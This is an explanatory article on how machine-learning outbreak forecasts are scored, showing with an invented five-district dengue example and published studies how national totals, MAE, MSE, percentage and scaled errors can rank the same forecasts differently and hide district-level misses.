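# Evaluating machine-learning forecasts of disease outbreaks: totals, error metrics and district-level misses

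## What an outbreak forecast predicts and how it is checked

An outbreak forecast estimates how many cases of a disease a place will report in a coming week or month. Health departments use these estimates to decide where to send fumigation crews, how many hospital beds to staff and when to start a vaccination campaign. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, date scientific outbreak forecasting to 1971, when Baroyan and colleagues published predictions of an influenza epidemic in the main cities of the Soviet Union. In 2013 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began FluSight, a challenge in which outside teams forecast the flu season. Similar efforts followed for Ebola, dengue and COVID-19, as Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024) recount in *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting*. Many of the newer forecasts come from machine-learning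 models, which a computer fits to past data with few built-in assumptions about how the disease spreads.

Checking a forecast means comparing it with the real count once that count is available. This is trivial for one number in one place. But a country may have hundreds of districts, some with a thousand cases and some with ten, and there are several reasonable ways to combine those comparisons into a single figure.

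### From past counts to a forecast

A forecaster starts from a table in which each row holds a district, a period (usually a week or a month) and a case count, which is the number of cases the district reported in that period. A district can be any area below the national level for which somebody counts cases and plans a response, so sizes vary widely. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, forecast flu in ten regions that together cover the United States. A dengue system in the Colombian city of Cali works with 174 areas of one square kilometre each, according to *DengueIA* (2026), an announcement by its developer, Universidad Icesi. Wadhwani AI, an Indian non-profit, divides the whole country into tiles of 500 by 500 metres, looks for the most vulnerable ones, and then regroups them into villages, districts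 and cities, as Aryan (2026) reported in *How Wadhwani AI Uses AI To Predict Disease Outbreaks*.

When areas are small or a disease is rare, many of the counts in the table are zero. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 forecasting models on 40 sets of outbreak data. In its Mexican Zika data, about three quarters of the counts are zero. Many tables also have columns for other data, such as rainfall, temperature, population or the number of online searches for symptoms.

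The developer then trains a model on past rows by adjusting its internal numbers until, given the counts up to some week, it predicts a number close to the count that followed. The developer repeats this for every week in the training data, sliding the window of past counts forward each time. Panja and colleagues, for example, used windows of 24 past observations to predict the next 12.

Once trained, the model can forecast periods that have not happened yet, and here two dates matter. The forecast origin is the date on which somebody makes the forecast, and no data from after that date may go into it. The horizon is how far ahead of the origin the predicted period lies. hubverse's *Defining modeling tasks*, part of a shared standard for collecting forecasts from many teams, links them with a formula:

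target date = forecast origin + horizon × length of one period

With weekly data, a forecast dated April 6, 2024 with a horizon of two is therefore a forecast for the week ending April 20.

The rule about later data also covers revisions, because health agencies keep revising old counts for weeks. A researcher who uses today's table to simulate a forecast from last winter is using numbers that nobody had then. Jafari and colleagues avoided this by using the version of each series that was available on the forecast date.

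A point forecast gives a single number, such as 120 cases in North district next month. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes with probabilities attached. The range can be very wide. In CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026*, the national forecast for the week ending April 11 was 970 to 7,500 admissions. A single figure of 3,000 would have hidden that uncertainty, though a hospital planner may find so wide a range unhelpful. Probabilistic forecasts also produce larger files, because each place and week needs several numbers. One team's FluSight submission, which CDC reproduces as an example of the format, has 5,865 rows for a single forecast date.

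Some forecasts estimate the week in which an epidemic will peak rather than a count. Rodríguez and colleagues distinguish predictions, which describe the most likely future, from projections, which describe what would happen under a specified scenario.

### Held-out data and the district error

A flexible model can reproduce its training data almost exactly and still predict the following month badly. Developers therefore judge the model on held-out data, which are rows they did not use to build or choose it.

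Held and Meyer tested forecasts of weekly counts of flu-like illness in Switzerland, using data from 2000 to 2016. They kept the last 213 weeks for testing and compared five forecasting methods with a naive forecast based on the same calendar week in earlier years. The best method one week ahead was a statistical model called hhh4, with a typical error (root mean squared error) of 1,769 cases, against 5,010 for the naive forecast. They also made forecasts running 30 weeks ahead over the last four flu seasons. In these, hhh4 did worse than the naive forecast, with a typical error of 8,749 cases against 6,527. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless readers know how far ahead the forecast was made.

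Which rows the developer holds out also matters. Jafari and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they trained on the earlier part of each region's record and tested on the later part. In the other, they trained on some regions and tested on regions absent from the training data. A city that already has years of its own counts in the model should look at results from the first kind of test. A city considering a model developed elsewhere needs results from the second, because its seasons, population and reporting habits may differ.

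Whatever the test, the basic unit of checking is the same: one forecast set against one reported count. Held and Meyer write *ŷ* for the forecast and *y* for the observation. For a district *d* in one period, the signed district error is

*e*<sub>d</sub> = *ŷ*<sub>d</sub> − *y*<sub>d</sub>

The error is the forecast minus the number of reported cases. If the forecast for a district was 120 cases and the district reported 150, the error is −30, and the minus sign means that the forecast was too low. A forecast that is too low can leave a district without crews or beds, while one that is too high sends them where they are less needed. Reported cases are an incomplete count of the real ones.

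### Kinds of model

Autoregressive models compute the next count as a weighted sum of the district's own recent counts. Tree-based models, such as random forests and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, each of which arrives at a number through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether last week's count was above 50 or whether it rained more than usual. Neural networks pass the past counts through layers of adjustable weights. They can use many kinds of data at once, but Rodríguez and colleagues note that their forecasts are somewhat harder to explain. The newest family is pretrained time-series models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM. Their developers train them on huge collections of time series from many fields, and a forecaster can then apply them to a disease with little or no further training.

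All four compete with mechanistic models, which simulate infection directly by moving people between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered.

In the comparison by Panja and colleagues, the pretrained models had the lowest typical errors overall, with the largest lead at long horizons. At short horizons, tree-based and other classical machine-learning models came close to them. Pretrained models did best on airborne and droplet-borne diseases, while the classical models did better on the more erratic mosquito-borne diseases, including dengue. Panja and colleagues left most settings at their defaults, so a carefully tuned model might well rank higher. Still, someone choosing a dengue model has no strong reason to start with the newer pretrained models.

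The results for flu are also mixed. Jafari and colleagues got their best results by combining several pretrained models into one, and found that methods built on large language models did worse than models designed for numbers. They tested point forecasts on past data, whereas *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* covers forecasts that teams submitted during real flu seasons. It found that no single type of model consistently beat the others. In the seasons when teams forecast flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones. That difference disappeared in the more recent seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions.

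### Systems in use and the evidence published for them

FluSight has the best-documented record. Each week CDC merges the eligible submissions into one combined forecast, an ensemble, which in late March 2026 drew on 41 forecasts from 32 groups. CDC evaluates the forecasts at the end of each season and publishes the results (CDC, 2026). In its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble was more accurate than 27 of 28 models, judged by the weighted interval score, a measure for probabilistic forecasts. Nine of the contributed models did worse than the simple baseline that CDC uses for comparison. CDC also warns that the ensemble may not reliably predict rapid changes, which is when hospitals would most like to have a forecast, and reported that accuracy had again fallen during such changes in the 2025–26 season.

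DengueIA, the Cali system, forecasts dengue up to three weeks ahead. Universidad Icesi developed its forecasting models with support from The Rockefeller Foundation, and on May 4, 2026 both announced an agreement with the city to put the system into use. The headline figure in both announcements was 93% "effectiveness". Further down, Universidad Icesi identified this figure as a Spearman coefficient, not the share of outbreaks correctly predicted, as the word "effectiveness" suggests.

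A Spearman coefficient measures how well two rankings agree, in this case the forecasts and the real counts, each sorted from largest to smallest. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The size of the numbers does not affect the score, so a system that always forecast exactly half the true count would score 1. Held and Meyer object to correlation as a measure of forecasts for much the same reason, since predictions always twice as large as the observations correlate perfectly with them. Icesi did not state whether it had ranked areas, weeks or both. If it ranked areas, a good part of the 93% could come from knowing which neighbourhoods always have the most dengue, which the health department presumably knew already.

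Icesi published a second figure that is closer to what a health department needs. Over three months, experts from the university and the city reviewed 91 priority areas and found that the system was right about a rise in risk in about 76% of cases. The Rockefeller Foundation's *DengueAI* (2026), the English announcement of the same day, gives the result of the same review as "more than 90% of cases". Neither organisation gave a breakdown that would let a reader reconcile the figures. The Rockefeller Foundation's impact report then restated the headline number as "93% accuracy". DengueIA may still be very useful if it is right three times out of four about rising risk in an area of one square kilometre, but that depends on how many rises it missed, which neither announcement reported.

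In November 2026 the consumer health company Haleon introduced Fever Forecaster, which aims to predict dengue outbreaks in Colombia up to six weeks ahead from satellite images, weather, case records and search trends. Robinson (2026), in *Haleon*, lists key statistics for the launch, including the lead time and the roughly 30,000 health professionals who will have access, but no measure of accuracy. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh has combined drone mapping with a model meant to show where dengue will rise over the coming month. Free Press Journal's *550 Dengue Cases In State; AI, Drone Mapping To Aid Prevention* (2026) describes the inputs but also gives no accuracy figure.

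### An invented example: five districts, three models

In this invented example, a health department has the full table of forecasts and counts for a country's five districts: Capital, North, South, East and West. The districts report 1,400 cases of dengue in one month, 1,000 of them in Capital. Three models, A, B and C, each made a point forecast for every district at the end of the previous month, so the horizon is one month.

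Each district also has an outbreak threshold, the case count above which the health department declares an outbreak there. The thresholds differ because 200 cases, for example, would be a quiet month in Capital but an emergency in East. In this month, every district except West exceeded its threshold.

| District | Outbreak threshold | Reported cases | Model A forecast | Model A error | Model B forecast | Model B error | Model C forecast | Model C error |
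|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 800 | 1,000 | 1,150 | +150 | 990 | −10 | 850 | −150 |
| North | 150 | 200 | 60 | −140 | 120 | −80 | 205 | +5 |
| South | 120 | 150 | 160 | +10 | 80 | −70 | 145 | −5 |
| East | 30 | 40 | 20 | −20 | 5 | −35 | 42 | +2 |
| West | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 0 |

Errors are again forecast minus reported count. Model A is 150 cases too high in Capital and 140 too low in North. Model B is too low in all five districts, but by no more than 10 cases in Capital, which has most of the dengue cases. Model C is 150 cases too low in Capital and within five cases of the reported count in every other district.

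The department can afford to run one of the three models next year. Which is best, given that the usual accuracy measures rank them differently?

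## Comparing the predicted total with the actual total

A health minister who wants one number will probably ask how the predicted national total compares with the actual total. Model A is by far the most accurate on this measure. Its five forecasts add up to 1,400 cases, exactly the number the districts reported. Model C's add up to 1,252, which is 10.6% too low, and Model B's to 1,200, which is 14.3% too low.

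Yet Model A forecast 60 cases in North, which had 200. The total still comes out right because the forecast for Capital was 150 cases too high. The error of the total, *E*, is simply the sum of the signed district errors:

*E* = *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> + … + *e*<sub>n</sub>

For Model A, *E* = 150 − 140 + 10 − 20 + 0 = 0. Overshoots in some districts offset undershoots in others, however large the errors are. A model that forecast 1,400 cases in West and none anywhere else would also predict the total exactly. The mean bias, *E* divided by the number of districts, has the same weakness. It is 0 for Model A, −40 for Model B and −29.6 for Model C.

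Small districts can also disappear from the total without any cancellation. If *Y* is the reported total and *y*<sub>d</sub> the count in one district, the total's relative error is an average of the districts' relative errors, weighted by their shares of the cases:

*E* / *Y* = sum over all districts of (*y*<sub>d</sub> / *Y*) × (*e*<sub>d</sub> / *y*<sub>d</sub>)

East had 40 of the 1,400 cases. Model B forecast five there, which was 87.5% too low but lowered the predicted national total by only 2.5%.

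One month's perfect total may be luck. But if Model A is too high in Capital and too low in North by offsetting amounts every month, the annual total will also be right, and North will be undersupplied all year. Averaging each district's signed errors over many months is an easy way to detect this pattern.

### Splitting the average error in two

The mean absolute error (MAE) avoids cancellation by dropping the minus signs before averaging:

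MAE = (|*e*<sub>1</sub>| + |*e*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*e*<sub>n</sub>|) / *n*

The models rank differently by MAE. Model C has the lowest, at 32.4 cases, and Model A, whose predicted total matched the actual total, has the highest, at 64.

The MAE is also the sum of two parts. The first is the size of the mean bias, which comes from predicting the wrong total. The second comes from misplacement, meaning cases that the model predicted in one district but that occurred in another.

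| Model | Error of the total | MAE | Part due to the total | Part due to misplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| B | −200 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| C | −148 | 32.4 | 29.6 | 2.8 |

To see why the split works, let *O* be the sum of all the overshoots and *U* the sum of all the undershoots. The total is wrong by *O* − *U*, while the absolute errors add up to *O* + *U*. This sum always exceeds the size of the error in the total by twice the smaller of *O* and *U*. For Model A, both are 160, so correcting its forecast would mean moving 160 cases out of Capital and South and into North and East. Each of those cases counts twice, once where it is surplus and once where it is missing, which gives 320 in absolute errors, or a mean of 64 across the five districts.

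The idea comes from geographers who compare maps. *Quantification Error Versus Location Error in Comparison of Categorical Maps* (Pontius, 2000) describes two kinds of error in a simulated map whose cells each have one category of land. The map may have the wrong number of cells in a category, or the right number in the wrong places. Pontius tested a model of house building in the Ipswich watershed in Massachusetts between 1985 and 1991. The model put new housing on 8% of the land, when the true figure was 2%, but still classified 91% of the cells correctly. He calculated that perfect placement alone would raise this to at most 94%, and a correct quantity alone to about 97%. The Ipswich model's total was therefore a bigger problem than its placement, which is the opposite of Model A.

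In *Components of information for multiple resolution comparison between maps*, Pontius, Thontteh and Chen (2008) extended the method to maps of a numerical variable, such as case counts by district. They also compared maps at several resolutions, and argued that how the result changes with resolution can matter more than the result at any single one.

Suppose the invented country has two provinces, one containing Capital and North and the other containing the remaining three districts. Model A is 10 cases too high in the first province and 10 too low in the second, so its absolute errors total 20 cases by province, compared with 320 by district. Model C's total falls only from 162 to 148, and Model B's stays at 200. An evaluation by province would therefore put Model A far ahead, even though the forecasts are the same.

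The zero for misplacement in Model B's row means only that all five errors have the same sign. Model B still put 82.5% of its predicted cases in Capital, which had 71.4% of the actual cases. If the health department multiplied all Model B's forecasts by 1,400/1,200 to correct the total, the forecast for Capital would rise to 1,155, but the forecast for East would rise only from five to about six. The MAE would increase from 40 to 62.

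### Why large areas are easier to forecast

With many districts, we can expect some errors to cancel in the total, and a short calculation gives the amount. Suppose there are *n* districts, and each district's errors average zero over time and have variance *s*². (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, *s*, is the typical size of an error.) Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two districts, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

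The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. There are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, each with a covariance of *r* × *s*². So:

variance of *E* = *n* *s*² + *n*(*n* − 1) *r* *s*² = *n* *s*² (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)

If the average district has *m* cases, the country has *n* × *m*. Taking the square root of the variance and dividing by the number of cases gives the typical relative error of the total:

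(*s* / *m*) × √[(1 + (*n* − 1) *r*) / *n*]

The first factor is the typical relative error in one district. When *r* is 0, the second factor is 1/√*n*, so the national relative error for a hundred districts is a tenth of the district error. When *r* is 1, the second factor is 1, and adding districts together does not reduce the relative error. For values of *r* in between, adding more districts brings the national relative error closer to √*r* times the district error, but never below it. The table gives the national error for districts with a typical error of 30%.

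| Number of districts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.0% | 11.1% | 21.6% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.3% | 30% |
| 400 | 1.5% | 9.6% | 21.2% | 30% |

Even a weak correlation makes a large difference. With 100 districts, going from 0 to 0.1 more than triples the national error.

Forecast errors in different places tend to have the same sign when something affects the whole country, such as an unusually wet season or a change in testing rules. This probably happened in Mozambique, where Yaari, Galanti and colleagues tested forecasts of malaria and diarrhoeal disease in the 11 provinces for *Infectious disease forecasting to support public health* (2025). Their long-range malaria forecasts were very poor in three provinces in 2020 and in three others in 2021. They suggest that COVID-19 restrictions, and perhaps changes in reporting, caused an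 unusual drop in cases. Because errors with the same sign don't cancel out when the provinces are added together, a national total that was accurate for several ordinary years may be badly wrong in an unusual one.

The formula also treats all districts as having the same number of cases. In the invented country, Capital has 71% of the cases, so errors in the other four districts can't offset much of an error there. If all five forecasts had independent errors of 15%, the total would typically be off by about 11%, compared with 6.7% if the districts were equal in size.

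### Malaria in Kenya and Bhutan

The clearest published illustration is a study that estimated past cases rather than forecasting future ones. In *Improving Imperfect Data from Health Management Information Systems in Africa*, Gething, Noor and colleagues (2006) estimated how many people Kenya's government clinics had treated for presumed malaria between 1996 and 2002. Only 35% of the monthly records existed, so they estimated each missing record from existing ones, giving more weight to those close by in place and time.

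To test the method, they removed a random tenth of the records, 6,349 in all, and estimated them from the rest. The removed records contained 1,899,234 cases, and the estimates added up to 1,891,136, a difference of 0.4%. The totals were this close partly because errors for different types of clinic offset each other. On average, the estimates were 58.2 cases a month too high for hospitals, 8.8 too low for health centres and 4.7 too low for dispensaries. There are many more dispensaries than hospitals, so these errors nearly balanced.

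The expected errors were much larger for smaller areas and shorter periods. Gething and colleagues calculated that 95% of annual national totals would be within 1.3% of the true value, compared with 12.2% for annual provincial totals and 35.3% for monthly district totals. Three quarters of the monthly district totals would be within 15.1%.

When Gething and colleagues pooled the test records into larger and larger groups, the variance of the average error fell in inverse proportion to the number of records, which matches the formula behind the table above with *r* = 0. They used that relationship to calculate these ranges, but it may be too optimistic for the real gaps. The test records could only come from clinics that had reported at least once, and a quarter of Kenya's government clinics never reported in the seven years. Estimates for clinics with no history of their own are likely to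 be worse, and those for neighbouring clinics with no history could easily be wrong in the same direction.

Wangdi, Singhasivanon and colleagues (2010) forecast malaria cases in Bhutan with a classical statistical model rather than machine learning. In *Development of temporal modelling for forecasting and prediction of malaria infections*, they fitted a seasonal autoregressive model to monthly cases in each of seven districts from 1994 to 2006, then compared its predictions with the counts for 2007 and 2008.

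| District | Actual cases, 2007–08 | Predicted cases | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarpang | 386 | 383.3 | −0.7% |
| Samdrup Jongkhar | 366 | 356.8 | −2.5% |
| Chukha | 80 | 77.1 | −3.6% |
| Samtse | 76 | 57.2 | −24.8% |
| Dagana | 51 | 49.8 | −2.4% |
| Pemagatshel | 41 | 44.2 | +7.7% |
| Zhemgang | 7 | 6.6 | −5.9% |
| Sum of the seven | 1,007 | 974.9 | −3.2% |

The predicted total is only 3.2% too low, although the model missed about a quarter of the cases in Samtse. Samtse had few cases, and the forecasts were very good in the two districts that had three quarters of the malaria cases. Hardly any of the total's accuracy comes from errors cancelling out, since six of the seven errors have the same sign.

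All these percentages probably make the model look more accurate than it is. They compare totals over two years, so an overestimate in one month could offset an underestimate in another. Wangdi and colleagues also appear to have chosen among candidate models partly by how closely each one matched the data from those same two years.

They fitted a separate model to the seven districts combined, and it predicted 1,089 cases, 8% too many. Bhutan's malaria programme would have had two forecasts of the same total, 114 cases apart. Forecasters call a set of forecasts coherent if the forecasts for the parts add up to the forecast for the whole. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation* (2025) describes two traditional ways to achieve this. The bottom-up method adds up the district forecasts, while the top-down method divides the national forecast among the districts in fixed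 proportions. Each uses forecasts from only one level. Newer methods combine both levels, giving more weight to forecasts whose errors have been smaller and allowing for correlations between those errors.

Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Model A's forecasts are coherent with a national forecast of 1,400, but its forecast for North is 140 cases too low.

### Recent forecasts at several levels

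In *CALYPSO*, a study from Virginia, Datta, Cui and colleagues (2025) scored the same models on a state total and on its parts. They forecast infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics and spreads in hospitals and nursing homes. Their system, also called CALYPSO, combines neural networks with a mechanistic model of 644 places, each a county or a group of healthcare facilities within a county. They compared it with an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences.

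The accuracy measure was *R*², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average. For the whole state, CALYPSO scored between 0.92 and 0.96 and the LSTM reached 0.91, so the two looked nearly equal. By region, however, CALYPSO averaged about 0.66 and the LSTM 0.45. The LSTM's worst region scored −0.85, which is less accurate than always predicting that region's average, while CALYPSO's worst scored 0.50.

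Part of the drop from state to region is unavoidable, because small counts vary more and *R*² is lower when the series has little pattern to predict. That does not explain the difference between the two models in the same regions, which was barely visible in the state score. Datta and colleagues used the state total in training. They saved a version of CALYPSO whenever its overall error, which included regions and individual places, or its *R*² on the statewide total reached a new best. A developer who keeps the version with the best total may be discarding one that does better locally.

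The study also gives reason to doubt that local mistakes will average out. Adding noise of about 3% to the input data for healthcare facilities cut the statewide *R*² to 0.62. CALYPSO links places through commuting and patient transfers, so a mistake in one place may affect the forecasts for others. If so, the errors are not independent, and the left-hand column of the table above does not apply.

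Yaari and colleagues scored malaria forecasts for each province of Mozambique separately. Their best forecast had an average error of 16% two weeks ahead, ranging from 9% in Zambezia to 23% in Maputo province. At 16 weeks, the average was 28% and the range was 14% to 45%. How much a province's case numbers varied over time explained 60–65% of the variation in accuracy between provinces. Each province's total combines many districts, so the errors in single districts may well be larger.

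Forecasts for a larger area can be less accurate when applied locally. *Local Influenza Forecasts Outperform State-Level Forecasts in the United States* reports that state figures smooth out local epidemics. Forecasts made for the local area had a weighted interval score 39.2% better than state forecasts one week ahead and 6.5% better four weeks ahead.

### A correct annual total with a late peak

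Errors cancel across months in the same way as across districts. Suppose that a model does nothing but repeat the previous month's count. In North, which had 10 cases in April, one season might look like this:

| Month | Reported cases | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| June | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| July | 200 | 60 | −140 |
| August | 120 | 200 | +80 |
| September | 40 | 120 | +80 |
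| October | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Season | 450 | 450 | 0 |

The seasonal total is perfect and the forecast is a month late throughout. A health department that relied on it would send the most fumigation crews in August, after the peak. The result does not depend on these particular numbers. When each forecast equals the previous count, the errors form a chain in which every count except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

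sum of errors = count before the season − last count of the season

This model will therefore predict the exact total for any epidemic that ends at the level where it began. The delay can be very harmful in a fast epidemic. *Tactical vs. strategic* reports that monthly dengue cases in Bangladesh rose from 980 in May 2023 to 42,960 in August.

The remedy is to score the timing separately. *Performance evaluation of an operational dengue forecasting system (D-MOSS) in Vietnam* does this for each province by measuring how many months apart the forecast and the actual cases peaked. It also compares the shapes of the two curves with dynamic time warping, which stretches or shifts one curve in time to best match the other. It uses both checks alongside an ordinary error measure, because a forecast may peak in the right month but at half the right height.

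### Decisions that need the total

For some decisions, the total is the right number to check. A ministry deciding how many dengue test kits to buy for the whole country needs to know how many patients there will be, but not where they live. At one kit per patient, it would have bought the right number using Model A's forecast. It would have been 148 kits short using Model C's and 200 short using Model B's, although both models have a lower MAE than Model A.

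In Kenya, the older method of scaling up incomplete records in proportion to the gaps gave 7.6 million malaria cases a year, while Gething and colleagues estimated 6.8 million. The difference is 800,000 courses of treatment a year, at a time when countries were switching to more expensive drugs. An error of 35% in one district in one month hardly matters for a national drug purchase if the national total is within 1.3%.

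In *Hierarchical forecasting of COVID-19 cases in Africa using machine learning models*, Shoko, Sigauke and Makatjane (2026) likewise say that long-term strategic decisions need aggregate forecasts, while day-to-day operations need short-term detail. They forecast COVID-19 cases in 54 African countries and summed the results to get totals for five regions and the continent, so that planners at every level would work from consistent figures.

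A purchaser can rely more on the total when supplies can move quickly. If the kits are in a central warehouse and a truck can reach any district within two days, the ministry can wait for the first reports from North and send more kits there. If the kits have to leave the capital a month in advance, the ministry also needs a good forecast for North.

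## Mean squared error and other average errors

By MAE, Model C is the best of the three models in the invented country and Model A is the worst. By mean squared error (MSE), the best is Model B. MSE is the average of the squared district errors:

MSE = (*e*<sub>1</sub>² + *e*<sub>2</sub>² + … + *e*<sub>n</sub>²) / *n*

The mean squared error (MSE) is 2,530 for Model B, 4,511 for Model C and 8,520 for Model A. Squaring removes the minus signs, as taking absolute values does, but it also gives large misses far more weight. A miss of 150 cases adds 225 times as much as a miss of 10. Squared cases are hard to picture, so many forecasters report the square root (RMSE) instead. Model B's RMSE is 50.3 cases. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, point out that MSE and RMSE always rank models in the same order, because the larger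 of two MSEs also has the larger square root.

Academic researchers favour squared error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals. In the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 21 of the 32 papers that scored forecasts used squared error, 10 used absolute error and 8 used percentage error. In one survey of businesses that he cites, by contrast, 44% of respondents used percentage error and only 9% used squared error.

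### How one large district can decide the MSE

Model C's squared errors add up to 22,554, of which Capital contributes 22,500, so the other four districts hardly affect its MSE. If Model C had forecast no cases in East and West, its MSE would have risen only from 4,511 to 4,850.

This happens because large districts tend to have large misses. A forecast that is 10% too low is wrong by 100 cases in Capital and by one case in West. After squaring, the miss in Capital counts 10,000 times as much. Dhaka can have the same effect on a pooled error for Bangladesh because it has far more dengue than most of the country's districts.

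MSE also combines two different faults, which a little algebra separates. Let *ē* be the mean bias, and write each district error as the mean bias plus a remainder:

*e*<sub>d</sub> = *ē* + (*e*<sub>d</sub> − *ē*)

*e*<sub>d</sub>² = *ē*² + 2*ē*(*e*<sub>d</sub> − *ē*) + (*e*<sub>d</sub> − *ē*)²

Now average the second line over all districts. The middle term disappears, because the remainders add up to zero, and this leaves:

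MSE = (mean bias)² + variance of the district errors

| Model | Mean bias | Squared bias | Variance of errors | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 8,520 | 8,520 |
| B | −40 | 1,600 | 930 | 2,530 |
| C | −29.6 | 876 | 3,635 | 4,511 |

Adding 40 cases to every Model B forecast would remove the model's bias and cut the MSE to 930, but it would also cause a false alarm in West. The forecast there would rise from 5 cases to 45, above the outbreak threshold of 20, in a month when West had 10 cases.

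The same formula is more useful for one district over many months, where it separates a consistent bias from erratic errors.

### Measures that adjust for size

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the reported count before averaging:

MAPE = average of |*e*<sub>d</sub>| / *y*<sub>d</sub>

Model B has the lowest MSE but the highest MAPE, at 45%, compared with 28% for Model A and 5% for Model C. Its miss of 35 cases in East makes up only a tenth of its squared error, but is an 87.5% error because the district had only 40 cases. *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (2026), which forecasts cases in Cyprus, uses MAPE as its main measure because it makes periods with very different case levels comparable.

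MAPE becomes unreliable when counts are close to zero. Suppose West had reported one case instead of ten. Model C's forecast of ten would then be 900% too high, and its MAPE would rise from 5% to 185%. Model B would then rank best, at 115%, because of a difference of nine cases in the smallest district.

The percentage error formula divides by zero when the observed count is zero. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) suggests adding a small value to such counts, such as the lowest non-zero count in the data. If that value is 1, a forecast of ten cases for a district with none has an error of 1,000%, which can still dominate the average.

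The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the average of the forecast and the count, so no error can exceed 200%. It also has a problem with zeros. If a district reports no cases, every positive forecast scores 200%, whether the forecast was one case or a hundred. Papers also define sMAPE differently. Panja and colleagues use the version with a 200% maximum, while *Federated Learning for Cross-Regional Epidemic Forecasting with Asynchronous Outbreaks* (2026) leaves out a factor of two, so its maximum is 100%. Forecasts that score 60% under the first formula would score 30% under the second.

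The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides by how much the district's counts usually change:

MASE = MAE of the forecast / MAE of the last-value baseline on the training data

The last-value baseline repeats the latest count. In the season shown earlier for North, its average error was 63.3 cases. If that season were the training data, Model A's miss of 140 cases in North would give a MASE of 2.2, and Model C's miss of 5 would give 0.08. The same miss therefore gives a lower MASE in districts where past counts fluctuated more from one report to the next. A MASE above 1 does not prove that the baseline would have done better, because the baseline error in the denominator comes from an earlier and perhaps quieter period, and from forecasts only one step ahead.

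The denominator of MASE can also be tiny. In Panja and colleagues' short-term test on dengue in Taiwan, the neural network N-BEATS had an MAE of 344 cases and the pretrained model Chronos-2 had 7, a ratio of about 50. Their MASE values were 4,175 and 0.2, a ratio of about 20,000, presumably because some of the 21 areas had almost constant counts in the training data. Panja and colleagues left out some MASE and sMAPE results, for COVID-19 in Canada and Chile and dengue in Malaysia, because so many counts in the test period were zero.

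Poisson deviance comes from the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts in which the variance equals the mean. For one district it is:

2 × [*y* ln(*y* / *ŷ*) + *ŷ* − *y*]

For small misses, the deviance is close to the squared error divided by the count. A forecast that is ten cases too low adds about 0.1 in Capital and 0.5 in North. If a district reports no cases, the deviance is twice the forecast. If the forecast is zero and any cases occur, the deviance is infinite, so a forecaster who expects no cases has to enter a small positive number. The average deviance is 5.1 for Model C, 38.6 for Model B and 47.6 for Model A.

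Evaluators can also calculate the MSE from the logarithms of the forecast and the count, usually after adding 1 to each to avoid the logarithm of zero. The error then depends on the ratio of the forecast to the count, so forecasting twice the count is about as bad as forecasting half of it. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) recommends logged or relative measures when case numbers differ greatly. Forecasters also apply the log transformation to probabilistic forecasts.

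Taking logarithms can overcorrect by giving small counts too much weight. East accounts for 78% of Model B's squared log error, and a forecast of three cases for a district with none scores worse than a forecast of 3,000 for a district with 1,000. *Phenomenological forecasting of disease incidence using heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (2017) reports a similar problem in fitting a dengue model, where the logarithm exaggerated fluctuations at the smallest counts. The final version of the model used square roots, which gave a better balance.

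*R*², which the Virginia MRSA study used, measures the improvement over always forecasting the average count, *ȳ*:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of *e*<sub>d</sub>²) / (sum of (*y*<sub>d</sub> − *ȳ*)²)

All three models score very well on this measure, even Model A, with 0.94. The measure compares each model with forecasting the average, 280 cases, for every district. That forecast is far off for both Capital and West, so almost any model beats it, and a model can score well just by identifying which districts are large.

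As an extreme example, suppose that Capital alternates between 800 and 1,200 cases and East between 20 and 60. A model that always forecasts 1,000 for Capital and 40 for East never predicts a rise or fall. Its *R*² is 0 in each district, but 0.92 when the districts are pooled.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Weight of a 10% miss in Capital relative to a 10% miss in West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
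| MSE | 8,520 | 2,530 | 4,511 | 10,000 |
| *R*² (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 10,000 |
| MAE | 64 | 40 | 32.4 | 100 |
| Poisson deviance | 47.6 | 38.6 | 5.1 | 100 |
| MAPE | 28% | 45% | 5% | 1 |
| MSE of log(1 + count) | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.006 | about 1 |

### Which forecast gets the best score

Forecasters are rarely certain about next month's cases. Suppose a forecaster knows that North is equally likely to have 20, 40, 60, 100 or 280 cases, but has to give a single number. The best number depends on the error measure used to score the forecast.

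| Forecast for North | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the mean) | **8,800** | 72 | 136% |
| 60 (the median) | 10,400 | **64** | 74% |
| 40 | 12,400 | 68 | **56%** |

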